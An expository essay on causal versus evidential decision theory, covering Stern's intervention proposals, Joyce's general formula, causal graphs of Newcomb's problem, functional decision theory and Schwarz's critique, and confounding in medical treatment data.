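The philosopher Nevin Climenhaga devised a case in which a burglar will pick one of the 1,000 houses in a neighbourhood at random, break down the door and steal everything he can. A woman sees in a crystal ball that her own front door will be down tomorrow morning. If she leaves the door alone, the burglar is the likely explanation. If she kicks it down herself, the probability that he burgles her house is only 1 in 1,000. Kicking the door will hurt her foot and has no influence on which house the burglar picks, so CDT recommends leaving it alone, while conditioning on her intervention favours kicking it down.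 Stern does not claim that the causal answer is clearly right, and the other answer is also intuitively appealing.

Stern proposes applying intervention to the evidence as well as to the act. The pregnant woman should update as if something outside the graph makes her baby underweight, independently of her smoking and the baby's genes. Her probability of the genetic condition is then 10% whatever she decides, so she has no reason to smoke. Likewise, the woman with the crystal ball should suppose that something unrelated to either her kick or the burglar brings the door down. The probability of a burglary is then 1 in 1,000 for both acts.

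This gives the causal answers, but it conflicts with the usual Bayesian rule of conditioning on what one has learned. The oracle said only that the baby would be underweight and did not rule out smoking as the reason. Stern defends the procedure with Frank Ramsey's idea that someone deliberating should treat her present decision as irrelevant to anything she already takes as settled. Normally only past events are settled, and assuming that decisions are interventions is enough to make her decision irrelevant to them. When some of the future is settled too, she has to assume the irrelevance separately.

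An agent can't follow this procedure if she is certain that her evidence will come true because of what she is about to choose, since she then can't suppose that something unrelated will bring it about. Gallow raised examples of this kind, and Stern answers that such an agent has no genuine choice, so the standards of rationality don't apply to her. The procedure also has no unique result when the evidence is vague, for instance when the oracle says that someone's lungs will blacken but not how badly.

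Stern describes an ordinary situation with the same structure as the crystal ball case. A patient's lungs are already black, and the best published model of smoking and cancer has a variable only for the state of the lungs after the choice to smoke. A doctor who knows that black lungs stay black would naturally set that variable to "black". Conditioning on that value could then create a false link between smoking and the patient's genes. Supposing an intervention on the lungs would avoid this. In this case it would also accurately represent what the doctor knows, because something other than the patient's next decision blackened the lungs.

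### Two conditions on the chances of choices

*The Chances of Choices* returns to Glymour and Meek's original aim of deriving CDT's recommendations from Jeffrey's formula. Stern had earlier thought that uncertainty about chances made this impossible. The new proposal adds a condition on what counts as a genuine choice.

It rests on a simple result. In Schwarz's example, deciding to smoke was evidence for H1 because H1 gave that decision a chance of 90% and H2 gave it only 10%. If both hypotheses gave it the same chance c, the decision would tell the agent nothing about which of them was true. In general, let the hypotheses have weights wᵢ, and let Pᵢ(O) be the chance of an outcome O on each. If the decision D is independent of O on every hypothesis, then

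P(D and O) = Σ wᵢ × c × Pᵢ(O) = c × Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ(O) = P(D) × P(O),

so D and O are independent in her beliefs too. With c at 50%, 250 of the 500 cases under each hypothesis are decisions to smoke. Of these, 225 lead to cancer under H1 and 25 under H2. That makes 250 out of 500, and the probability of cancer stays at 50%.

Stern considers two conditions that would make the chances agree:

- **Chance Transparency:** a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain what chance she has of choosing each option.
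- **Chance Indifference:** a choice is genuine only if all the options have the same chance. With two options, each has a chance of 50%.

An agent who believes that her choice satisfies Chance Indifference will also believe that it satisfies Chance Transparency, but an agent can know the chances even when they are unequal. If she is certain that she has a 70% chance of deciding to smoke, her decision gives her no evidence about H1 or H2, which is all Schwarz's example requires.

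Some philosophers of action hold that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to observe themselves, and Stern suggests that this could support Chance Transparency. Chance Transparency is still a strong assumption, because people often know roughly what they will do without being certain of the exact chance. An old worry is that someone who already knows how likely she is to choose each option has nothing left to deliberate about. Chance Transparency requires agents to have this kind of knowledge, which Stern tried to avoid in the 2016 dissertation.

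It also doesn't resolve the pregnant woman's case. Even if she knows every relevant chance, including the chance that she will decide to smoke, deciding to smoke still makes the genetic condition less likely given a low birthweight. Someone who accepts only Chance Transparency has to set exotic choices aside.

Chance Indifference covers them. Unlike Lewis, Stern allows chances to depend on the agent's evidence. Suppose the woman starts with a 50% chance of deciding to smoke. In the invented figures, 40% of babies are underweight if their mothers smoke and 20% if they don't, so learning that her baby will be underweight raises the chance that she decides to smoke to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or two-thirds. Her options no longer have equal chances, so her choice is no longer genuine. To treat it as genuine, she must consider only possibilities in which the low birthweight is unrelated to her decision,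 which gives her the same answer as CDT. Chance Indifference therefore gives a reason for the updating procedure that had looked rather arbitrary.

Chance Indifference may well be false. People come to decisions with habits, characters and genes that make some options much more likely than others, as Stern acknowledges. The problem seems especially clear in easy decisions. Someone who likes money and can have either $10 or nothing will almost certainly take the $10. Chance Indifference implies that this is not a genuine choice, although she has considered the options and picked the better one. By this standard, the more reliably a person acts on good reasons, the fewer genuine choices she makes. Her reasons are part of what makes the chance so high, which counts against the reply that the inclination comes from her and not from the chances.

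Glymour and Meek's own definition makes the chances agree, but only by making them all zero. In their models, the value that actually holds is "no intervention" and interventions are merely hypothetical, so their chance is zero under every hypothesis. But conditioning on an event with probability zero is undefined in Jeffrey's theory. An agent who reasons about such interventions is asking what would be likely if she did something she is certain not to do, rather than what is likely given something she might do. Her reasoning is much closer to the imaging used by Sobel and Joyce.

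Stern does not claim that Chance Indifference is true, and is content for readers to reject it as naive. If it is false, and no weaker assumption can replace it, then an agent who maximises expected utility by Jeffrey's formula will sometimes depart from CDT even when all her choices are interventions. Stern suggests that this could start a new argument against CDT's recommendations. A causal decision theorist could avoid the argument by replacing Jeffrey's formula with that of Lewis and Skyrms, but then the two camps would disagree about the rule after all.

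## 1999 to 2018: should the counterfactual part be separate from the utility calculation?

Glymour and Meek tried to give EDT and CDT a single rule, Jeffrey's formula, but that formula already commits its users to conditional probabilities. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce proposed a more general formula that uses probabilities under the supposition that an act is performed, and lets each theory specify its own kind of supposition. If this works, EDT and CDT share a utility calculation and differ only in the counterfactual part.

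### A formula with a gap

Let P_A(S) be the agent's probability for S on the supposition that she does A, whatever kind of supposition she uses. Then

EU(A) = Σ P_A(S) × U(A and S).

This is Jeffrey's formula if P_A(S) is P(S | A), and a version of CDT if P_A(S) is P(S | do(A)) or the result of imaging. Joyce also proved a representation theorem that covers both. A representation theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility.

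Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, uses cr(w : a) as a placeholder in the expected utility formula, where w is a way the world might be and a is an act. Replacing it with the agent's credence in w conditional on a gives EDT, and replacing it with her credence that w would come about if she did a gives CDT.

Some ways of filling in the counterfactual part are better than others. Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, imagine someone who supposes that she tries to leap over a tall building and concludes that she would clear it. Unless she has very unusual beliefs about her muscles or gravity, she is probably irrational, however much or little she wants to reach the other side. They treat the older versions of CDT as competing accounts of how to suppose correctly. On one account, a supposition is accurate when it matches the chance of the outcome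 given the act, and an agent who is unsure of that chance should average the possible values, weighted by her confidence in each. If she is equally confident that a treatment has an 80% chance of curing her and that it has a 40% chance, her probability of a cure on the supposition that she takes it should be 60%, regardless of how much she values being cured.

People also need subjunctive suppositions when they have nothing to decide. Investigators who have just seen an explosion may want to know whether a certain chemical was present. If they add its presence to everything they know, they still believe that the explosion happened, so they can't use it as evidence against the chemical's presence. They have to set aside their belief in the explosion, suppose that the chemical was there, and work out what would have followed. If there would have been no explosion, they can reject the hypothesis.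 A method of supposing that kept leading investigators to reject true hypotheses would be bad whatever anybody wanted. So a counterfactual module can be tested by more than the quality of people's choices, although that may be the only direct test for an act that nobody performs.

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* uses almost the same formula, but defines the probabilities under a supposed act as whichever ones make the formula measure how choiceworthy that act is. Nobody could then work out those probabilities first and ask afterwards whether to use them in decisions. Elstein and Williams, by contrast, regard supposing as something people do anyway, which decision theory puts to use. Both accounts allow us to write the counterfactual part as a separate term in the formula, but only Elstein and Williams give it a function independent of decision theory.

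### Three graphs of Newcomb's problem

In the 2010s, participants in an online debate took the separation further. One side held that CDT covers only how to use P(outcome | do(act)), and that a separate counterfactual module calculates it. In their view, causal decision theorists take two boxes only because they draw the wrong graph, and someone using CDT with the right graph would take one. The other side used "CDT" to mean the formula together with the usual way of calculating the probabilities in it.

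The debate involved three graphs. In each of them the choice and the prediction both affect how much money the agent gets, and the graphs differ in how they connect the choice to the prediction:

- Independent: no connection between them
- Shared cause: Choice ← Disposition → Prediction
- Choice first: Choice → Prediction

Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, half of all people are disposed to one-box, and everybody acts on their disposition. In the independent graph, let p be the probability that the million is in the box.

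| Graph | P(million \| do(one box)) | P(million \| do(two boxes)) | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | p | p | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |
| Shared cause | 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Choice first | 99% | 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The same formula produces every row. In the last row, the choice has no parents, so intervening gives the same figures as conditioning, and CDT recommends taking one box.

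The independent graph doesn't fit the problem. If the choice and the prediction are independent, the predictor is right about a share p of one-boxers and a share 1 − p of two-boxers, and these can't both be 99% because they add up to 100%. Some participants accused causal decision theorists of assuming this graph, but a causal decision theorist can start with the shared-cause graph, which contains the correlation, and reach the independent one during the calculation by deleting the arrow from disposition to choice.

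Once she sees from the calculation that she is going to take both boxes, her probability of getting the million falls from 50% to 1%. The recommendation stays the same, but her first estimate of what she would get was far too high.

The argument for putting the choice before the prediction in the graph assumes a predictor that can't be wrong. If the arrow from disposition to choice is deleted, somebody with a one-boxing disposition can take both boxes and find the million. The problem rules that out, so deleting the arrow changes the problem. To keep the choice and the prediction connected, defenders of this graph made the prediction a descendant of the choice. They accepted that the arrow then runs backwards in time, and one of them compared a perfect predictor to a time traveller.

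Their opponents replied that arrows must follow physical causation. The predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses, and it can predict accurately by examining whatever will cause her choice, so the choice need not influence the prediction. The reply seems right for the usual story, which excludes backward causation. Keeping a correlation intact is also a poor reason for reversing an arrow. The same reasoning would justify replacing Smoking ← Gene → Cancer with Smoking → Gene → Cancer, which would imply that people should abstain from smoking to change their genes.

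An experiment could, at least in imagination, distinguish the two graphs. Suppose the predictor fills the boxes for 1,000 people, and then a lottery decides which boxes each of them takes. A predictor that relies on people's dispositions will be right about roughly 500 of them. If the predictor is still right about 990, then setting the choice from outside changes the prediction, and the choice-first graph is correct about interventions, however strange the physics. Two people who draw different graphs therefore disagree about a fact, even if they share all their values and follow the same rule. The shared-cause graph remains awkward when the predictor can't, even in principle, be wrong. Stern concluded instead that no intervention is available with such a predictor and that the agent should condition on her act.

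### Spohn's early decisions

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defended two-boxing from 1976 but later changed his mind. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that a causal decision theorist should take one box. His argument uses a causal graph whose arrows all run forward in time.

He begins with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight tonight shows that she intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. She gets the money whether or not she later drinks it. By noon she will have no reason to drink it, and she can foresee this tonight, so it is hard to see how she could form the intention.

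Spohn points out that ordinary graphs contain acts but leave out the decisions that produce them. He adds a node for the decision, by which he means the whole complex of beliefs, desires and intentions that leads to the act, and calls the result a reflexive model. If she decides before midnight, the graph is

Scan ← Decision → Drinking.

She should decide to drink, because that brings her $10,000 and a few bad hours, while deciding not to drink brings her nothing. He takes being decided to include refusing to reconsider, so she drinks at noon.

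He gives Newcomb's problem the same structure:

Prediction ← Decision → Choice

If the decision affects the prediction, deciding on one box is worth $990,000 and deciding on two is worth $11,000. If the graph leaves out the decision, the choice and the prediction are still connected, and the only way to show this with the remaining nodes is an arrow from the choice to the prediction. Spohn calls this a shadow arrow because it stands for the omitted common cause. The choice-first graph can therefore give the right answer without describing backward causation.

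Eells had also included the decision in his graph, but he put the common cause further back:

Prediction ← Unknown factor → Decision → Choice

His tickle defence works on this graph, so taking both boxes is better. The two philosophers therefore disagree about whether the decision influences the predictor or only shares a cause with the prediction. Spohn makes the same distinction for smoking. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, he would smoke, as CDT recommends. If the desire caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person should neither want to smoke nor do it. He considers himself a causal decision theorist because he counts a correlation between an act and an outcome only when the intention behind the act causes both.

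The obvious objection is that people in Newcomb's problem hear about the boxes after the predictor has filled them, so their decisions come too late to affect what is inside. Spohn answers that a rational person may have been committed to taking one box all along and only discovers this when she deliberates. People have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that no polar bears live in Africa, and he thinks commitments can be similar. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account, and it does seem weak, because a standing disposition that someone discovers in herself looks more like Eells's unknown factor than like a decision.

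### Three places to intervene

Spohn changed the graph and also had the agent evaluate her decision instead of her act. Anna Salamon's LessWrong post *Decision Theory* lists three things that an agent using causal graphs could set: her act, the physical circuitry between what she senses and what she does, or the output of the algorithm that she is an instance of.

Setting the output of an algorithm is the least familiar of these. An algorithm is an abstract procedure, and several physical objects can carry out the same one. Two calculators that both check whether 7 divides 1,331 will give the same answer, though neither affects the other. Soares, in *notes on can you control the past*, uses such a case to explain why he would say that the million is there because one-boxing is the output of the algorithm that he and the predictor's model both run, rather than because he takes one box. The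 idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. His *Timeless Decision Theory* adds nodes to causal networks for computations whose results nobody knows yet.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the difference between setting inner workings and setting an output. In the version in Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), each player gets 2 units if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the opponent runs the same algorithm as the agent but can't examine her.

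| What the agent sets | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Her act | Two boxes | Defect |
| Her inner workings | One box | Defect |
| The output of her algorithm | One box | Cooperate |

An agent's circuitry affects a predictor that scans it, but it has no physical effect on an opponent who never scans it. If she sets only her circuitry, she therefore defects against that opponent. If she instead sets the output of the algorithm, she determines what both players do, so she chooses between 2 units and 1.

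She doesn't have to be certain that they run the same algorithm. Suppose she has credence q that they do, and treats the opponent's choice as independent of hers if they don't. Cooperating then gains her 1 unit with probability q and loses her 1 unit with probability 1 − q, so she should cooperate if q is above one half.

These alternatives don't fit neatly into a division between module and utility calculation. If EDT and CDT differ only in their modules, they use different probabilities for the same list of acts. But Salamon's agents rank different things, such as acts in one case and outputs in another. Someone has to specify the options before the module can calculate probabilities for them.

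### Locating a mistake

The separation is attractive mainly because people then know where to look when an agent chooses badly. Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent that trades on the stock market and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can perfectly predict the agent. His policy is to send a message asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and he predicts that the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it will refuse. The message explains all this.

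An agent that follows EDT pays when it gets the message, since paying is conclusive evidence that there is no scandal. With the chances as given, the expected losses are:

- An agent that would pay: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- An agent that would refuse: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

The scandal is equally likely for both, and paying does nothing to prevent it. The agent's preferences are not at fault, since it wants to lose as little money as possible. Replacing P(scandal | pay) with P(scandal | do(pay)) makes the agent refuse without changing its preferences.

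Soares and Fallenstein find a fault in CDT by the same method. In their example, an agent is about to face a copy of itself in their Prisoner's Dilemma. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the agent reprogram itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 units. If the agent can reprogram itself only after the copying, CDT recommends against doing so, because a change in one would no longer cause a change in the other. Each then gets 1 unit. The agent's preferences are the same at both times, and only its counterfactuals have changed. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that giving a machine the right preferences isn't enough, because preferences determine a best act only in combination with a method for constructing counterfactuals.

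Both examples support treating the module as a distinct part with its own faults, but they don't show that one can design it without knowing anything about the rest of the agent.

### Would anything still be causal about it?

If CDT is just the formula, and the module may use any graph, then CDT can recommend one box or two. The module could even output ordinary conditional probabilities, in which case CDT would recommend exactly what EDT does. Critics of the separation say that the founders of CDT didn't mean this, and that a theory whose recommendations depend on whatever module its user chooses should have another name.

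This is partly a dispute over a word. Spohn argues that two-boxing can't define CDT, because Eells recommended two-boxing and everyone classifies his theory as a form of EDT. That is a fair point about the label, but the objection is also substantive. The formula alone doesn't determine which act to choose, so someone who defends only the formula hasn't yet defended a decision theory. *Causal decision theories*, an article on the wiki Arbital, similarly complains that many academic discussions take the counterfactual probabilities for granted, as if they were "heaven-sent".

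Defenders of the separation can answer by limiting the module. A causal module must hold fixed whatever the act does not influence, and its arrows must represent influence correctly. The choice-first graph is then wrong for an ordinary predictor, and CDT recommends two boxes again. With these limits, defenders can reasonably blame the module for some of CDT's difficulties. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that some of the supposed problems for CDT when agents know something in advance about the consequences of their choices are instead problems for theories of subjunctive supposition. Without limits, blaming the module would protect CDT from any counterexample, since one could always say that the agent had supposed badly.

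### A module that has to predict its user

A counterfactual module needs a model of the world, and the world contains the agent. To predict what she will do, the model may have to include her utility calculation.

Suppose that someone can take $6 or $7 and knows that she always takes the option she values most. Her module evaluates the supposition that she takes $6. If it keeps everything she knows about herself, it follows that she values the $6 at least as much as the $7. That would be a reasonable conclusion about a stranger seen taking the smaller sum, but it is useless for her own decision, because the same reasoning would make any option look best once she supposed that she took it.

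Deleting the arrows into her choice prevents this, because the choice then no longer depends on her values and supposing it gives the module no information about them. But if an exact copy of her is facing the same choice elsewhere, she may want to conclude that the copy would take $6 too. Deleting the arrows also blocks that inference, which runs back through the calculation she and the copy share. Setting the output of the algorithm instead keeps the inference about the copy, because both acts are downstream of the output, and still blocks the one about her values, which are upstream.

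A program can also do the two jobs one after the other. It first predicts what will happen, assuming that the algorithm returns "$6". It then drops that assumption and applies its actual values to the prediction. Within the prediction, the agent and her copy may both believe that $6 is best, but the utility calculation receives only the predicted amounts, so $6 still counts as less than $7. This is a good case for separation, because a false belief that is harmless within the prediction would cause a wrong choice if it reached the utility calculation.

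The two parts are harder to separate when the utility calculation itself has effects. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that might overheat, where some acts take more computation than others. To predict the temperature, the counterfactual module needs an estimate of how much work the utility calculation will do, and a graph that replaces the whole agent with a single choice node leaves that information out. They think a graphical model could probably capture such cases, but say it isn't yet obvious how. An engineer could write the two parts as separate pieces of code, but the module would still need a description of the utility calculation, and changing that calculation would change the module's answers.

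### Acts that the past rules out

If the world is deterministic, the past and the laws of nature allow the agent only one act. Every other act is inconsistent with facts she can't influence, but her module still has to compute what would happen if she took it. Kment discusses a bet that Arif Ahmed designed as a problem for CDT in this situation. The agent is certain of determinism, and her payoff depends on whether yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together make it impossible for her to raise her arm now.

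| | They rule out raising it | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Leave it down | $1 | −$10 |

She has no influence over the past or the laws, so CDT on its usual reading holds the column fixed, and raising her arm is better by $9 in both columns. Yet if she raises it, she can be certain that the past and the laws did not rule out her raising it, and she loses $1. If she leaves it down, she can be certain that they did, and she wins $1. Ahmed thinks she should leave it down, and Kment agrees.

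Unlike in Newcomb's problem, the better result for raising her arm is impossible, because to win the $10 she would have to do something that the past and the laws exclude. CDT gives weight to that case because its usual suppositions allow a small violation of the laws, just enough to make the act happen. Kment keeps the general formula but changes the supposition. The agent should hold fixed whatever her decision doesn't influence, but evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those fixed facts. She should therefore use EDT on the assumption that the fixed facts determine her act, use CDT on the assumption that they don't, and average the two results, weighted by how likely she thinks each assumption is. This rule gives Ahmed's answer about the bet, and it agrees with ordinary CDT in some versions of Newcomb's problem but not in others.

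Kment places the problem in the counterfactual part of causal decision theory (CDT), while Adam Elga argues that it may lie in the utility formula. Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* concludes that causal decision theorists must either give up a verdict about particular cases or abandon every theory that values an act by its expected value on the supposition that the agent performs it. A causal decision theorist who abandons those theories can no longer present her own as an instance of Joyce's scheme, so she and a follower of EDT would disagree about more than which kind of supposition to use. Fusco replies to Elga that CDT's probabilities shift as the agent becomes more confident of what she will do, and uses this to avoid an assumption in his proof.

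### Acts that logic rules out

The output of a deterministic program is a mathematical fact, and Soares and Fallenstein begin with the problem this creates for EDT when the agent is such a program. If the module knows enough to be certain that the program won't take an act, that act has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on it are undefined. Adding some randomness keeps the probability above zero, but can make the act misleading evidence. Suppose an agent would take the best act only if cosmic rays disturbed its circuits. Conditional on taking that act, it has probably been damaged and would give up a good deal to have itself reset, so the act looks worse than it is.

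CDT can still calculate P(outcome | do(act)) for an act of probability zero, because an intervention sets the act regardless of its usual causes. The calculation needs a graph with a single node for the act. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate model of a computer contains transistors but no such node, and that CDT doesn't specify how to construct a graph that has one.

Agents that set the output of their algorithm face a larger difficulty. The supposition "this algorithm returns A" is a mathematical falsehood whenever the algorithm actually returns B. Soares and Fallenstein describe an attempt to reason about such suppositions with formal proofs, as part of updateless decision theory, which the programmer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. The procedure gets a mathematical description of the environment and of the agent's algorithm, and works like this:

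1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome, go through the available policies and look for a proof that if the algorithm returns this policy, this outcome follows.
3. Return the first policy for which there is such a proof.

The procedure doesn't have to find the agent in its environment or count its copies, because a proof that a policy leads to an outcome already covers them. But in logic a false statement implies everything. For example, suppose a program always returns "Low" in an environment where High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. Since the program provably never returns "Medium", one can prove that if it returned "Medium", the outcome would be 3. The procedure may therefore report Medium as the best policy, although High is better.

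Soares and Fallenstein report a result from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that the problem disappears when the procedure is choosing for itself. Suppose there were a proof that the procedure does not return some policy. The procedure could then derive that this policy leads to the best outcome, so it would return the policy, contradicting the proof. If the mathematics is consistent, no such proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein add that this result does not solve the problem for the program that always returns "Low".

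This seems to be the clearest case against full separation. The proofs act as the counterfactual module, and the search for the best outcome acts as the utility calculation. The module is reliable when its answers determine the choice but unreliable when some other program makes the choice, so one can't tell whether it works without knowing what uses it.

Even a perfect understanding of proofs would not cover opponents who only roughly resemble the agent. Suppose that an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. This calculation takes the 80% as given, but Soares and Fallenstein say that there is not yet a satisfactory way to work out how one algorithm's output bears on another's, and they are not certain that the question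 is meaningful.

### Schwarz's case against functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed these ideas into functional decision theory (FDT), which has replaced the earlier theory, according to LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory*. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and then published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018).

As Schwarz presents it, a follower of FDT asks what would happen if FDT recommended an act, while a follower of CDT asks what would happen if she performed it. Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. CDT recommends taking both boxes for $1,001,000. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left out the million. Schwarz finds such advice insane. His own example is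 someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. But she is already being blackmailed, so she can no longer avoid it. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

Schwarz's technical objections concern the module. Mathematicians suppose false things, for instance that there is a largest prime, in order to derive a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions worked like that, then supposing that FDT recommended two boxes would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million. FDT needs a way to suppose a mathematical falsehood without everything following from it, and Schwarz says nobody has a good model of this. The results might not even be probabilities. After supposing the falsehood, the agent should presumably still be certain of elementary arithmetic.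 But arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, so she would be certain of some premises and reject what follows from them, which the laws of probability forbid.

He also asks whether FDT would have recommended different acts in other problems if it had recommended a different act in this one. If so, an agent might choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act in another problem. In one of his cases, a man is considering whether to have children. He is sure that they would make his life miserable, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. So FDT recommends having children, although his choice can't affect whether he was born.

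Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses A. This would avoid supposing a mathematical falsehood, because there could be such people even if she isn't one. It is also close to setting one's inner workings in Salamon's scheme, so an agent who reasoned this way would give up cooperation with an opponent whom those workings don't affect.

FDT changes the utility formula as well as the counterfactual part that Joyce's formula leaves open. Schwarz says that if FDT differed from CDT only about what would happen if the agent did A, it would be a special case of CDT as Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Sobel and Joyce understood it. But in the blackmail case, refusing is supposed to be good because the agent would then not be blackmailed, and an agent who isn't blackmailed has nothing to refuse. FDT therefore evaluates refusing by considering situations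 in which the agent does not refuse. The general formula, as Kment states it, gives weight only to situations in which she performs the act. FDT needs a formula that assigns values to recommendations instead.

The last of his arguments concerns the utilities. Schwarz grants that agents who resist blackmail and cooperate with their twins may do better over a lifetime, but an engineer could get the same behaviour from CDT by changing what the agent wants. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners who both stay silent get 1 year each, and two who both confess get 5 each. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. Suppose that each minds the other's years in prison as much as her own:

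| | Twin stays silent | Twin confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2 years in total | 10 years in total |
| Confess | 10 years in total | 10 years in total |

Silence is now better if the twin is silent and no worse if she confesses, so CDT recommends it without any unusual supposition. Someone who sees the prisoner stay silent can't tell whether she is selfish and supposes that she sets the output of her algorithm, or cares about her twin and uses ordinary causal suppositions. Newcomb's problem would distinguish them, because Schwarz's caring agent still takes both boxes. He doesn't count this against her, since he thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

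## Since 2012: can a fuller correlational model do the causal model's work?

Some defenders of EDT leave the agent's desires alone and add to her beliefs, whereas Schwarz kept ordinary causal suppositions and changed her desires. They think conditioning leads to bad choices only when the probability distribution leaves too much out. If the distribution covers enough of the world, including the agent and whatever leads to her decision, conditioning on an act gives the right probabilities, and causal arrows add nothing that matters for choice. On this view, an arrow is shorthand for a pattern of dependence and independence among variables. One can still ask why the world contains such patterns, but these defenders hold that the answer makes no difference to what anyone should do.

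If they are right, a counterfactual module needs only a correlational model. People who debated this online in the 2010s often argued about medical data, because doctors' reasons for giving a treatment are usually also reasons to expect a bad outcome.

### Sicker patients get the drug

HAART (highly active antiretroviral therapy) is a combination of drugs against HIV. In the critics' example, doctors are likelier to give it to patients who are already very ill, so treated patients die more often. The critics asked how a rule that compares P(death | treated) with P(death | untreated) could avoid withholding a drug that saves lives. Here are some invented figures for 1,000 patients:

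| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400, of whom 240 die (60%) | 100, of whom 80 die (80%) |
| Mild | 100, of whom 5 die (5%) | 400, of whom 40 die (10%) |
| Everyone | 500, of whom 245 die (49%) | 500, of whom 120 die (24%) |

In both severity groups, treated patients die less often than untreated patients, but overall the treated die twice as often because 80% of them are severe cases. Adjusting for severity, with the two groups weighted equally, gives death rates of 32.5% if everyone gets HAART and 45% if nobody does.

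A sensible follower of EDT would not use the bottom row. If she has examined her patient, she knows whether the case is severe and conditions on that, so she compares 60% with 80%, or 5% with 10%, and decides to treat.

Suppose instead that she has no information about severity. Then her choice can't respond to it, so her treating the patient is no evidence that the case is severe. Her probability of a severe case stays at 50%, and her probabilities of death are 32.5% and 45%. The 49% describes patients whom other doctors decided to treat after examining them. Defenders of EDT complain that critics apply the rule to a model of other people's decisions as if that model described the agent's own.

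People can easily make the same mistake with a prediction market that estimates what will happen if a government adopts some policy. The price partly reflects the circumstances in which governments adopt such policies, but a citizen deciding whether to support one needs to know the effect of the policy itself.

The critics reply that a doctor who sets the 49% aside is no longer following EDT. She sets it aside because the other doctors' choices depended on severity and hers does not, which sounds like a causal belief. A defender of EDT can describe it as a belief that severity is correlated with treatment in the other doctors' cases but not in hers. Both descriptions seem accurate, so the example alone doesn't show whether she needs causal knowledge.

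### Conditioning on every input

The general argument for EDT starts from a causal graph. Let X be the act, Z all of its parents (the inputs to the decision), and V all the other variables. Let R be the product of the conditional probabilities of every variable except X, each given its parents.

1. The graph gives P(x, z, v) = P(x | z) × R.
2. To condition on x and z, divide by P(x, z), which equals P(x | z) × P(z). The factor P(x | z) cancels, so P(v | x, z) = R / P(z).
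3. To intervene on X, drop the factor P(x | z), so P(z, v | do(x)) = R. The inputs are not descendants of the act, so they keep the probability P(z). Hence P(v | do(x), z) = R / P(z).

The two results are the same. If the outcome Y is one of the variables in V, adding up over the others gives

P(y | x, z) = P(y | do(x), z).

In the HAART figures severity is the only input, so the 60%, 80%, 5% and 10% are intervention probabilities as well as conditional ones.

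Once the agent holds the inputs to her decision fixed, she can ignore everything upstream of her act, including her own thinking, which is too complicated for her to model. A follower of EDT can therefore draw causal graphs and delete arrows as a follower of CDT does, and treat the procedure as a quick way of conditioning. Eells's tickle defence is the special case in which the inputs are the agent's beliefs and desires.

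The argument assumes that the agent's beliefs have the independences the graph implies and that she knows the values of the inputs. If both assumptions held in Newcomb's problem, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, because once the agent had conditioned on her disposition, she would learn nothing more about the prediction from her choice.

An evidentialist who wants to take one box must therefore reject one of the assumptions. She can say that she doesn't know her disposition, or that her beliefs don't fit any graph of physical causes. Suppose she and an exact copy are about to reason from the same inputs. She knows the inputs but hasn't yet worked out the conclusion. Her act is still evidence of what the copy will do, although she has no physical common cause left to condition on. So the equivalence explains why EDT and CDT agree in ordinary medical cases, but it doesn't resolve their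 dispute about predictors and copies.

### Which variables are inputs?

Like Simpson's survival figures, the HAART table fits a second graph, in which treatment affects severity. If doctors recorded severity a month after treatment, and HAART made many patients severely ill, the drug would cause the rise in the death rate from 24% to 49%. The doctor can't tell from the distribution over the three variables which graph is right, so she can't use it to decide whether to condition on severity.

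Defenders of EDT have two replies. The first is that an agent already knows the inputs to her own decision, since no decision rule can work without access to them. The doctor read the patient's chart before she prescribed anything, and she can know this without a complete causal model.

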